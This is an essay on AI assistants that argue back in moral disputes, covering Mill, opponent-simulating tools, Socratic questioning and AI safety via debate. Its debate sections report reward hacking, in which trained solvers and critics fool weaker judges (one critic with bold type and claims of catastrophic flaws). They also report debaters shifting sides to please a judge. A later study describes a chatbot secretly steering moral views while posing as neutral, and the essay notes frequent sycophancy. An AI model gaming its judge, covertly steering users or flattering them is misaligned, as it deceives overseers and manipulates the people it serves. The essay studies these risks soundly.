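John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for hearing opposing views in *On Liberty* (1859). He was writing against censorship, but his reasons also apply to someone who has never heard the other side. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues reduce them to three. The opposing view may be true. If it is false, it may still contain a part of the truth that the prevailing view lacks. And even if it is wholly false, people who never argue with it come to hold their own view as a "dead dogma", which they can repeat but not explain. Mill counted four reasons, because he separated forgetting the grounds of an opinion from forgetting what it means. As an example of forgetting the meaning, he said most Christians of his day honoured the saying that the poor are blessed but took their standards from the customs of their country.

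Mill thought opponents mattered more in ethics than in mathematics. All the arguments in geometry are on one side, so a student can understand a theorem by learning its proof. In ethics, he thought, three-quarters of the case for a disputed opinion is explaining away whatever seems to favour a different one. He wrote that "he who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." The user's reason for eating pork is that pigs make no plans. Until the user can say why the same reason doesn't excuse killing a healthy dog, they don't know whether it is a good one.

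None of this requires the siblings to agree. The user may understand their own view better and still hold it. Or each sibling may accept part of the other's view, so that the user admits the lost months count for something but still buys the pork. Agreement comes closest to being required if the sister is right, because the user then has to accept her view to gain the truth. But even then, agreement wouldn't show which of them had been right.

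### How CONSIDER works

In May 2026, Hohnen-Ford and colleagues at the University of Oxford described CONSIDER, a prototype they built on Mill's argument. It is intended for what they call radical moral disagreements, which have seven features. People's views conflict and are incompatible, often over something they must decide together. The dispute persists even under good conditions for discussion. Feelings run high, positions become more extreme, and people try to silence one another. The conflict damages communities, and the two sides don't trust the same evidence.

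Two of these features shaped the design. First, people often treat their position as part of who they are, so a challenge can feel like an attack on them or their group. Second, there may be no principled middle position, so there is no good reason for a tool to nudge people towards the midpoint of an opinion scale. The siblings' dispute is probably too friendly to count as radical, but the same conflict of values can be bitter in another setting.

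CONSIDER offers a fixed list of topics, including immigration, abortion and war. If the list also included meat, the user would begin by narrowing the subject to a particular case, such as the pigs on one farm. An AI agent would ask what the user believes, why, and how strongly, and would write a summary for the user to correct. A second agent would write a profile of an opponent, listing the opponent's core values, firm commitments, likely claims and main reason for rejecting the user's view. This opponent might believe that a pig's life belongs to the pig, and that no pleasure from eating justifies taking it. A third agent would argue from this profile. Afterwards, other agents would analyse the transcript and show the user where the two sides agreed, where they differed and where they might agree on things they hadn't discussed.

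The designers have the system write the profile before the argument starts so that the user's wording can't gradually reshape it. An opponent invented during the conversation might only contradict whatever the user just said, or concede a little more with every reply. To keep the discussion civil, the designers tell the agent to help clarify the user's values instead of trying to win. It mixes objections with questions, restates the user's reasoning, and tries to find out whether a disagreement is about facts or values.

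Nobody has yet evaluated CONSIDER with ordinary users. Sixteen experts tried it at a seminar in February 2026, and their discussion raised seven risks. Users might come to prefer arguing with a machine to arguing with people. They might adopt the machine's summary of their values as their own. The opponents might represent only a narrow range of moral outlooks, which seems likely because a few values accounted for most of the models' reasons in the study by Russo and colleagues. Users might also become more entrenched, treat the session as a contest to win, or find it distressing. Finally, the tool might encourage people to think that software can solve a social problem.

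The prototype may also fail to prevent loops. It runs on Llama 3, an old model by current standards, and can't search for evidence. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues admit that it may therefore recycle generic arguments. If it answers every point by saying that a pig's life belongs to the pig, the conversation will loop just as it did with the polite assistant.

### Is a pretend opponent good enough?

Mill wanted people to hear arguments from "persons who actually believe them", and recommended a devil's advocate only where no real opponent existed. Experiments on groups suggest that he was right to prefer real opponents. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one in which people discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant learned that two others shared her preference for a low sum. In some groups another person argued for a high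 sum, either because they believed in it or because the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate. The researchers had written the arguments in advance, so they were identical in both cases.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier comparison of the two, the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for what they already believed. In their own experiment, authentic dissent again did better, this time on the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Charlan Nemeth suggests that this is because real disagreement stimulates a person's own thinking, while nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending.

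An assistant that opposes whoever it is talking to is playing devil's advocate, and the user knows it. It could partly make up for this lack of sincerity by attributing its arguments to people who believe them, such as McMahan, who thinks that the interests of a well-kept animal outweigh the diners' pleasure. It also has an advantage over a sincere opponent, because it argues against vegetarians as well as meat-eaters, so its influence won't all run in one direction if it argues both sides equally well.

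*When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest thing to a trial of an AI opponent. In groups of three, 217 students discussed whether a self-driving car should protect its passenger, sacrifice the passenger to save ten pedestrians, or choose at random. Some groups were all students. In others, GPT-5 was secretly the third member, either as a supportive teammate that sought consensus or as a contrarian that questioned assumptions and offered alternatives. Fewer than 30% of the students who had an AI teammate detected it.

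The supportive teammate did more for the students' reasoning. In groups with a supportive teammate, students gave a reason or a qualification for 86% of their claims on average, compared with 77% in the contrarian groups and 76% in the all-human ones. The contrarian modestly broadened the students' moral language, mostly by drawing out more appeals to care. About a fifth of all students changed their decision. The estimated chance of a change was 30% with a contrarian, 21% with a supportive teammate and 17% with neither, but these differences could easily have been due to chance. A student's initial choice was a much better predictor of whether they would change it.

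This result is some evidence against the idea that opposition makes people reason better, but it isn't decisive. The discussions lasted ten minutes, and the contrarian questioned whatever came up instead of defending a worked-out position as CONSIDER's agent does. Groups with an AI teammate also had one fewer student than the all-human groups, so the AI wasn't the only difference between them. The contrarian groups kept returning to care and fairness throughout the discussion. Jin and colleagues interpret this as productive re-examination, but counting moral themes can't show whether the groups were doing that or repeating themselves.

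### Questions without a position

An assistant can also challenge the user without taking the other side. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) propose an assistant that questions people about their beliefs, as Socrates did. It would start with no set of values, and the user would always speak first and last. Lara and Deckers prefer this to a machine that people simply obey, because people would lose the skill of judging for themselves, and nobody would be left to challenge the machine's mistakes as reformers once challenged slavery. They also prefer it to a machine that works out what follows from values the user has entered, because such a machine would seldom lead the user to question those values.

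Lara and Deckers give their assistant six jobs. In the conversation about the pork, it would check the facts, such as how pigs usually travel to slaughter, and ask what the user means by "harm". It would look for errors in logic, perhaps by asking whether parents may kill a child because they gave it life. It would point out when a conclusion departs sharply from common sense. It would warn the user about things that cloud judgement, including tiredness and the time since their last meal. Lastly, it would help the user act on a decision, for instance by finding another farm.

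These questions are less neutral than they look, because anyone who asks whether parents may kill their children is making an argument and has chosen which of the user's beliefs to test. Lara and Deckers also want the assistant to press users to be consistent, though they point out that calling consistency good is a moral judgement, not a truth of logic.

Questions can also go in circles. Suppose the assistant asks why plans matter, and the user replies that a creature without plans has nothing to look forward to. The assistant asks why that matters, and the user says that death then takes nothing away, which is what they said at the start. The user has only reworded their view, and the assistant has given them nothing new to consider. Mill admired Socratic questioning as a means to knowledge but thought it a poor place to end. The question about the stray dog works better because it introduces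 a case that the user's answer has to fit. After a few such questions, the assistant should say what it thinks the answers imply so that the user can correct it.

### Staying unsure

Some users may need help staying uncertain for a while, which models don't usually do themselves. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that people often decline to choose when moral considerations are closely balanced, but the models tested almost never did, even when the task allowed it. Cooper and Velásquez (*Narration-of-Thought*, 2026) tested four models on 100 everyday dilemmas. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, up to 72% of a model's answers expressed no doubt before committing to an action. That figure fell to between 1% and 24%, depending on the model, when the researchers told the models to list the people affected, predict the consequences and state what was uncertain before deciding.

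*Staying with the Uncertainty* (Greco, Xu and colleagues, June 2026) compared three uncertainty strategies for an assistant: multiplying perspectives, preserving tension and reflecting on the process. In the pork conversation, an assistant might ask how a vet would see the pig's death, keep both the pig's good life and its lost months in view, or ask what has made the user more or less sure since they began. The paper also tested a baseline assistant, a persuasive one and a sycophantic one, and all six produced distinguishable conversations. The uncertainty strategies differed in the quality of engagement they sustained, but not in how much users revised their positions.

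The users in this simulation were also language models, each of which played an assigned persona and filled in questionnaires before and after the conversation. No single model was best at playing people. Open models reproduced human ambiguity by having different personas disagree, while closed models had each persona hedge. The way the personas were written also affected how realistically the simulated users changed their minds. The simulation is useful for deciding which strategies to try on people, but it can't show that any strategy would help a person think.

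An assistant that preserves uncertainty could easily go back to saying that it all depends on one's values. To avoid this, it has to say what the user is unsure about: "You're sure that suffering matters, but you haven't decided whether lost months do." The user will also have to act while still unsure, because the family has to order the half pig by autumn.

### Should the assistant say what it thinks?

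The assistant could also state and defend its own considered view. It might say, "I think a painless death does take something from a pig, because I'd say the same about a dog. I'm less sure that this settles whether you should buy the pork. I'd change my mind if I've missed a difference between pigs and dogs."

An assistant that argues for its own view has advantages over the other roles. It gives the user a definite claim to attack, and if it agrees with the user, it can say so instead of inventing an objection. It is also more candid than an assistant that uses questions to lead the user to a conclusion, which has the same influence without admitting it. And if a model can be said to hold views at all, an assistant that argues for its own is closer than one playing a role to the sincere opponent Mill wanted.

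The main objection is that users may defer to the assistant's view instead of examining it, which is partly why the companies' policies generally favour reticence. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, tested this with 165 people and 18 moral dilemmas. In two conditions, participants first heard recordings in a robotic voice, which they believed were an AI's answers. On 12 of the dilemmas, these answers went against the usual moral judgement. On an index where lower scores mean more conformity, people scored 1.56 when the supposed AI gave only its answer, 1.23 when it added a sentence or two of justification, and 1.12 when six actors unanimously gave the unusual answer instead.

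Giving reasons therefore doesn't protect users from an assistant's influence, and may increase it. But the experiment can't show whether people found the reasons convincing or deferred to the assistant merely because it gave some. A similar doubt applies to *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), in which about a third of participants reversed their verdict on a dilemma after reading a model's counterargument. The study didn't test counterarguments from people for comparison. Verdicts on imaginary dilemmas may also be easier to change than behaviour. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that neither AI nor human advice changed people's behaviour when their choices had real consequences.

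The assistant's view may also be less considered than it sounds. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's verdict on the same conflict could depend on how the researchers asked for it. A user who hears only one confident answer cannot tell whether asking differently would have changed it.

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, distinguish machines that inspire people to think from machines that act as authorities. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, similarly holds that AI could improve on human moral teaching only by strengthening people's capacity to decide for themselves. An assistant could state a view and still meet this standard if it first let the user give an answer and reasons, a chance the participants in the conformity experiment did not have. It should then offer reasons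 that the user can check without trusting the assistant, and say which it is least sure of. No study has compared an assistant like this with an assigned opponent or a Socratic questioner, so the case for it rests mostly on argument. Arguing back seems reasonable when a user asks for the assistant's opinion, but harder to justify otherwise.

Mill thought that free discussion often hardens the people who take part, because they reject a truth more violently when an opponent proposes it. He thought the benefit goes to the calmer bystander who listens to both sides. This is a concern for any assistant that argues back, because the user is a participant in the argument. The user could be a bystander if two AI systems argued with each other instead.

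## The case for two debaters and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a person as a way to supervise systems more capable than the people in charge of them. A person can often check an answer they couldn't have found themselves, but some answers are too complicated even to check. A second system might help by pointing to where the first one's answer goes wrong.

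In a moral conversation, the method would give each view an advocate and make the user the judge. It might also discourage loops, because a debater who only repeats a point leaves the other side's reply unanswered and will probably lose.

### How a debate works

The procedure is a game in which a judge asks two debaters a question. Each debater states an answer, and both may choose the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. Developers who use debates for training reward the winner. Afterwards they can ask the trained system for its answer without holding a debate.

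Irving and colleagues give the example of a person who asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of argument, each looking for a point the other can't answer, instead of listing everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or the weather in February. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses because she has abandoned her original answer.

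The method relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, a debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible, since the other debater will expose anything false.

An example from arithmetic shows how a weak judge could supervise a strong debater. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,498 prime numbers below one million, and the judge can only add and check whether a single number is prime. Alice must also say how many primes are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half and gives a count for each part, and they repeat the process. After about 20 splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect players and enough turns, a judge who can make only quick checks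 could settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

The arithmetic works because the debate ends in a claim the judge can test. But the siblings might narrow their dispute to whether a pig's lost months matter, which no judge can test. Irving and colleagues themselves thought someone could accept that debate works for telling a picture of a cat from one of a dog and still easily doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

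To test whether the second debater helps, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an assigned answer and the judge questions it. They usually assign the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy is like talking with an assistant that argues back, except that the consultant doesn't choose its side.

Early results were mixed. Debates of one or two turns did not help people answer questions about a story they had little time to read. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that longer debates did help when the debaters could quote from a story hidden from the judge, and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found the same with language models as debaters. But *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that when the debaters had no hidden text, debate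 did not consistently beat letting a model judge answer alone. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training debaters made judges more accurate, but it also described an older problem, that a dishonest debater can make an argument too long and tangled for an honest one to refute briefly.

### An experiment with 507 people

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested whether debate could correct people's existing beliefs. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as quantum computers and supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten questions about each, every one with a true and a false answer. For example, judges had to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the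 1970s or only paid for research into them before giving up. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed will tend to choose the second answer.

Before the debate, each of the 507 judges chose an answer and said how confident they were. About half began with the right general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then each argued for one of the two answers in three turns of at most 100 words, and the judge chose again. Some judges saw a consultant instead. Others read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, which tested whether the correction carried over.

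| What the judges saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate on the same question | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate on a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A debate, with a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| A debate, with a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from a debate on the same question and from both kinds of voting were statistically significant, while the other changes could have been due to chance. The researchers calculated the votes afterwards by combining individual judges' answers. Groups that discussed the question after the debate did no better than before they talked, at 62.2% compared with 63.0%.

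These results are encouraging but limited. Judges who saw a debate began about ten percentage points below those who saw a consultant, so they had more room to improve, and they finished only about nine points ahead. More than four in ten still chose the false answer after the debate. However, confident judges were more often right. Counting only those who were at least 75% confident after a debate raised accuracy from 61% to 74%.

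### Model judges and uniform panels

Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 decisions from language models acting as judges. Some models did better with debate and others did worse. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could have been due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The larger models probably knew many of the answers from training, so they had less to gain from debate.

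The researchers then formed panels of three or seven model judges and let them discuss the question. They instructed some judges to begin with the right general belief and others with the wrong one. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who alone held the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for judges who alone held the wrong answer. In panels of seven, judges in the minority abandoned the right answer 16.5% of the time and the wrong answer 8.6% of the time.

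The main cause seems to be conformity. In panels of three, judges in the minority were about three times as likely as those in the majority to change their answer, and far more likely still when the researchers demanded a consensus. Conformity doesn't explain why correct minorities gave way more often than incorrect ones, especially since the correct ones were slightly more confident. The wrong answers may have been more persuasive, or the models may have been more stubborn when instructed to hold a false belief. The difference may also be partly chance, because it was not significant in an analysis that controlled for confidence.

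The pattern reversed when the researchers mixed models and gave them different personas. In varied panels of seven, correct minorities gave way 11.1% of the time and incorrect ones 27.8%. Discussion also raised these panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, but slightly lowered that of uniform panels. So if an assistant asked seven copies of itself about the pork and they came to agree, that would be poor evidence that they were right.

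### Controversial facts

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied debate about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong feelings. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics as judges, and gave them claims such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The 121 claims came from an existing dataset in which experts had checked each one against scientific articles. In half of the 896 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against the claim, citing sources, and the judge could question them. In the other half, the judge questioned a single consultant.

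Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, after consultancy. People with mainstream views benefited most from having two debaters, finishing at 71.1% with debate and about 56% with consultancy. Sceptics improved under both methods, from 62.0% to 69.0% with debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% with consultancy, and the difference between the methods could have been due to chance.

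The difference seems to arise because a single consultant can easily talk people out of a correct answer. When a judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge kept the right answer only 49.3% of the time. This is a concern for any assistant that argues back, because a user who hears one confident case may not know what the other side would have said.

Debate also made people's confidence more accurate than consultancy did. The measure was the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. People scored 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with consultancy. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, so people who had questioned a consultant would have done better by giving that answer every time.

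These findings apply directly to the factual parts of a moral dispute. If the siblings disagreed about whether pigs suffer during stunning, they would probably do better to hear from two advocates with sources than from one. They would still have to decide whether killing pigs painlessly is wrong.

### Questions without an answer key

Carro and colleagues left moral questions out of their 2026 experiment because nobody could have scored the answers. A debate might have changed a judge's mind about euthanasia, but the researchers could not have told whether the new view was better.

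The same team had already tried debate on such questions in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025). They asked four models for their views on 300 moral and other subjective questions, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time and needs to pass. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently across rewordings, and treated these answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated one another in front of a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

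Before some debates, the researchers described the judge to a model as someone likely to disagree with its belief, then let the model choose its side. The models often switched to the judge's presumed side, but rarely did so when they had no information about the judge. In a private conversation, the user's views are usually apparent to the assistant, so two debaters that both leaned toward those views might not disagree about much.

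The models were more persuasive when they argued for their own beliefs, which gives some support to Mill's preference for sincere opponents. However, when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing who held which belief, it usually rated the arguments models made against their own beliefs as clearer and more relevant. An argument can therefore win a debate without being the clearer or more relevant one. When the debaters took turns, the judge also favoured whoever spoke second in almost every pairing of models.

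The judge's own view may have mattered more than the debaters. When different models debated the same question, the judge chose the same answer about 85% of the time. This is partly because some of the questions were easy, such as whether a judge should take a bribe.

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) avoided this difficulty by selecting questions that divide people, including 143 moral dilemmas. Models that often gave neutral answers when asked directly took sides more often when they judged a debate. On the moral dilemmas, the share of neutral responses fell by 57 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 53 points for GPT-4o, but only 3 points for one small Llama model. The choice of debaters hardly affected how often a judge declared a tie. Across all the questions, GPT-4o did so in 33–40% of debates and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 8–11%. These models are old,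 but the result is a reason not to let an even-handed assistant judge a debate on the user's behalf.

### When the standard decides the winner

Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, are more optimistic. They think debate is most valuable on questions without fixed answers, where better reasoning could in principle defeat any position. Their system, CHAL, gives each debater an outlook, such as that of an empiricist who trusts observation. Each debater keeps a map of its belief, with definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims, and gives every item a strength between 0 and 1. No claim can be stronger than the weakest thing it depends on. The system then calculates the strength of the debater's main conclusion from its n claims:

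strength = (average strength of the claims) × n ÷ (n + 1).

In each round, the debaters challenge items on each other's maps. The defender can refute the challenge, concede it or put it off. A separate model, the adjudicator, scores both sides for logic and for ethics, and combines the scores using weights the user chose. If one side leads by at least a set margin, it wins the exchange, and a losing debater must weaken the part of its map that was challenged. Otherwise the point remains unresolved.

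This design has a clear advantage over ordinary debate because it records what each side has conceded. The formula is less convincing, because a debater could raise the calculated strength of its conclusion by splitting one claim into two. One claim of strength 0.8 gives the conclusion a strength of 0.4, while two such claims give it about 0.53.

In Giovannelli and Kent's study, an empiricist and a supernaturalist debated whether free will exists. Each of three adjudicators judged ten debates of five rounds. The empiricist did better when the adjudicator considered only logic, or logic together with an ethics of duty, because the supernaturalist's claims failed challenges about testability. The supernaturalist won with similar arguments when the adjudicator considered only the ethics of duty.

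In the pork example, the same arguments can produce three different results under the scoring rule, depending on how much logic and ethics count. Suppose an adjudicator gives the sister's challenge 0.6 for logic and 0.9 for ethics, and gives the user's reply 0.8 for logic and 0.5 for ethics. The user wins by 0.2 if only logic counts, and the sister wins by 0.4 if only ethics counts. If they count equally, the sister leads by 0.75 to 0.65, so nobody wins if the required margin is 0.15.

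### What a moral debate can establish

A debate can still help a moral conversation a lot. It can expose a false premise, as when one debater points out that the farm sends its pigs to an ordinary slaughterhouse, or an inconsistency, as when a debater asks about the healthy stray dog. It can also reveal a hidden harm. If the farm bought its piglets from a breeder who kept sows in crates, the debater arguing for the pork would have no reason to mention it, but the opponent would. In each case the user can check the point without trusting either debater.

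Debate cannot establish which side is right when the verdict depends on the judge's values. In the holiday example, Irving and colleagues assume that the judge can rank any two destinations. A good debate then leads to the destination the judge would prefer after hearing the strongest objections. Two judges who ranked destinations differently would choose different ones, and neither would have made a mistake. Likewise, if the user gives little weight to a pig's future and the sister gives it a lot, the same excellent debate could lead them to opposite verdicts.

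Defenders can reply that this is good enough for a private conversation, where the user is trying to decide what to think and is entitled to be the judge. On this view, a debate is useful if it shows users what they believe after hearing both sides. That is reasonable if users weigh the arguments, but people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Psychologists call this belief bias, and Irving and colleagues list it among their main worries.

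Some moral views also rest on many considerations, a point Lewis made against double crux. Under the original rules, a debater wins by finding one flaw in the other's case. That is unfair to someone with five modest reasons, who might lose one and still have a good case. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters say how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the speaker has overstated it.

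Their rules also allow a debater to argue that nobody can settle the question in the time available. Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and Bob would have to answer by naming an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. This would improve on the original conversation about the pigs, where the assistant said that everything depended on one's values, because a debater who said that would have to defend it against an opponent.

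### Playing to the judge

If developers reward debaters for winning, the debaters may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), from Google DeepMind, shows both this danger and the promise of debate. The researchers trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the solver trained alone, it soon learned to fool the judge, so its rewards kept rising while its real accuracy fell. With a critic added, accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed there. Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers.

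However, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a post about the work that the critic learned to use bold type and capital letters and to insist that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. In early experiments without a limit on the length of its visible criticism, it fooled the judge and accuracy collapsed. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that a related problem is inherent in training a model against its own verdicts, because those verdicts do not reliably track correctness.

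The DeepMind team could see the cheating because they had the correct answers to the problems, but a moral debate has no such check. If a debater learned that model judges respond well to appeals to autonomy, which dominated the models' reasons in the study by Russo and colleagues, it might appeal to autonomy in every debate. It would win more often, and an observer might conclude that it had become wiser.

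One proposed remedy is to use several different kinds of judges. Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote in 2018, and in 2026 Voudouris and colleagues argued that varied juries could make judges' systematic errors harder to exploit. A trick that works on one judge may fail on another. The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues gives this some support. Voting produced the best results among human judges, and discussion helped varied model panels but not uniform ones. Adding more judges of the same kind did not help. However, the researchers did not test voting in varied model panels, and their debaters had not trained to exploit the judges.

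A jury's vote on a moral question depends on who is on the jury. Five people who eat meat and two vegetarians will probably approve of eating the pork. An assistant would be more useful if it reported how the jurors divided and why. If all of them rejected the argument that the pigs owe their lives to farming, whatever they thought about eating meat, that would be a good reason to drop the argument. If they divided over how much an animal's future matters, the user would know which question remained. The jurors should also vote before they talk, since models can change their judgments when they discuss moral dilemmas with one another.

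### A debate inside a conversation

An assistant could stage a short debate when a user asks for one, or offer one when a conversation starts repeating itself. The two would first agree on a narrow question, such as whether a pig that makes no plans loses anything that matters by dying painlessly. The user would write down their answer, their reason and how confident they were, to check later whether anything had changed.

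The assistant would then run two copies of the model, one for each side, without telling either what the user thinks. Both would write at the same time in each round, so neither would have the last word. Three turns of 100 words each would take the user about three minutes to read.

The advocate for the pork might begin, "To lose something, you have to have wanted it. This pig wanted food, company and mud, and it had them." The opponent might write, "If a painless death takes nothing from an animal, nobody needs a reason to kill a healthy dog." In the next round the advocate could move the debate from whether the loss counts to how much it counts by answering, "I accept that the dog and the pig both lose some future pleasure, but I think the loss is small enough that a family's meals outweigh it."

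That progress depends on the advocate being free to concede. In their 2025 experiment, Carro and colleagues told the debaters never to concede or abandon their side. This rule makes for a clean contest, but a debater who runs out of replies can only repeat itself. CHAL's approach is better for a conversation because it allows a point to be refuted, conceded or put off. The assistant could also reject any turn that adds nothing to the map of the argument.

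After the last round, the user should be able to question both sides. The assistant would then ask which points had changed the user's view, and let the user decide whether anyone had won. If the user asked for a verdict, the assistant could get verdicts from several different models and explain how they were split.

Because the same model would write for both advocates, they could still overlook the same consideration or accept the same false claim about pigs. The user could reduce this risk by adding the sister's actual objections before the debate began. None of the experiments described here had people judge a debate about a moral question, so it's unclear how much such a debate would help, or whether users would find it more enjoyable than informative. A debate would also waste time on some questions. For example, a user who only wants to know where the farm kills its pigs can ask the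 farmer.

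## Whether people change their minds for good reasons

Suppose the user starts 80% sure that buying the pork is fine and, after a long talk with an assistant, is only 40% sure. People who want assistants to hold back would worry, because the same assistant could be moving many others in the same direction. Those who want assistants to argue would be pleased, as long as the user had found a good reason. To judge which reaction is right, we need to know whether the user responded to a reason or to pressure, flattery or tiredness.

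### Five tests for a change of mind

No single test can separate reasons from pressure, but five together come fairly close.

1. The change lasts. Someone who gave in just to end an argument will probably drift back within days. Prejudices last too, though, so lasting is not enough.
2. The person can state the reason that moved them and the best objection to it. The user might say that the pig loses months of good life, and that a critic would reply that it never made plans for them.
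3. The change carries over to related cases. If the lost months count against killing a pig, they should also count against killing a lamb, unless the user can point to a difference.
4. An equally skilled case for the other side would not have moved the person as far. If the assistant could just as easily have made the user 95% sure, its skill explains the change better than the merits of its arguments do.
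5. The person still endorses the change after learning how it came about, for example that the assistant had instructions to put them off pork.

### A neutral coach with a hidden target

Good evidence supports the fear of influence. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate eight scenes from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one scene, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. In another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After rating each scene, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. They discussed four of the scenes with it, and for the other four they chatted about something harmless, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated the scene again after each conversation, and 47 of them rated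 all eight scenes once more about two weeks later.

The bot that discussed the scenes tried to lower the participant's rating if it was above 5 and raise it if it was below 5. Its instructions described it as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and told it never to reveal which way it was pushing. It mainly used questions and comparisons. To make people stricter, it brought up irreversible harm or victims they had overlooked. To make them more lenient, it brought up the wrongdoer's motives and the pressure they were under.

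The ratings it tried to raise went from an average of 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. The ratings it tried to lower fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0, and then to 6.8. Average ratings of the control scenes hardly changed. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing stronger over the two weeks, but the difference between the immediate and later ratings was not statistically significant. Some of the lasting drop in the ratings it tried to lower may also be ordinary drift towards the middle of the scale, because ratings of control scenes that people first rated above 5 also fell over the two weeks.

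Participants found the two bots equally likeable and equally convincing. Teng and colleagues infer that people did not notice the influence, though asking them directly would have given better evidence. Participants' views on how much punishment the wrongdoers deserved changed only slightly and inconsistently. This is a little suspicious, since we might expect someone who had found a good reason to think worse of the manager to want a harsher penalty. The researchers reply that the bot's instructions mentioned only the immorality ratings, and that punishment is a separate judgement.

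The bot's instructions, rather than the merits of each case, decided which way people moved. The considerations it raised were still relevant. A manager's motives matter, and so does the harm to better-qualified colleagues, so someone who hears only one of these should move a little towards the view it supports. The problem was that the bot selected which considerations people heard. A participant who had heard both might have ended up where they began, with a better understanding of why. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against secretly steering people than against giving them arguments. It also shows that an assistant can steer people while seeming neutral, so making it sound balanced isn't enough to make it harmless.

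### Influence without instructions to persuade

An assistant can change people's views even when nobody has told it to persuade them. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people in the UK rated feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Most then talked aloud for about ten minutes with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. In some conversations, the researchers instructed the model to hold that feminism had not gone far enough, in others that it had gone too far, and in the rest they assigned it no position. They never told it to persuade anyone. A control group recorded their own views without talking to an AI.

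Compared with the control group, people moved about 1 point towards "not far enough" when the model was assigned that view, and about 0.4 points towards "too far" when it was assigned the opposite view. They also moved about 0.4 points towards "not far enough" when the model had no assigned position. An assistant that doesn't take sides may therefore still influence people through a leaning from its training.

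Frantzi and colleagues found no evidence that people changed their minds because the model flattered them. They used another model to check each conversation for social sycophancy, which they define as avoiding any real challenge to the user, either by agreeing or by softening every objection until it has no force. It appeared in 87–98% of conversations, depending on the condition, and had no association with how far opinions moved. Because so few conversations lacked it, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on opinions. Sycophancy was associated with a stronger feeling that the AI agreed with the user, a better mood and a higher opinion of the AI's persuasiveness.

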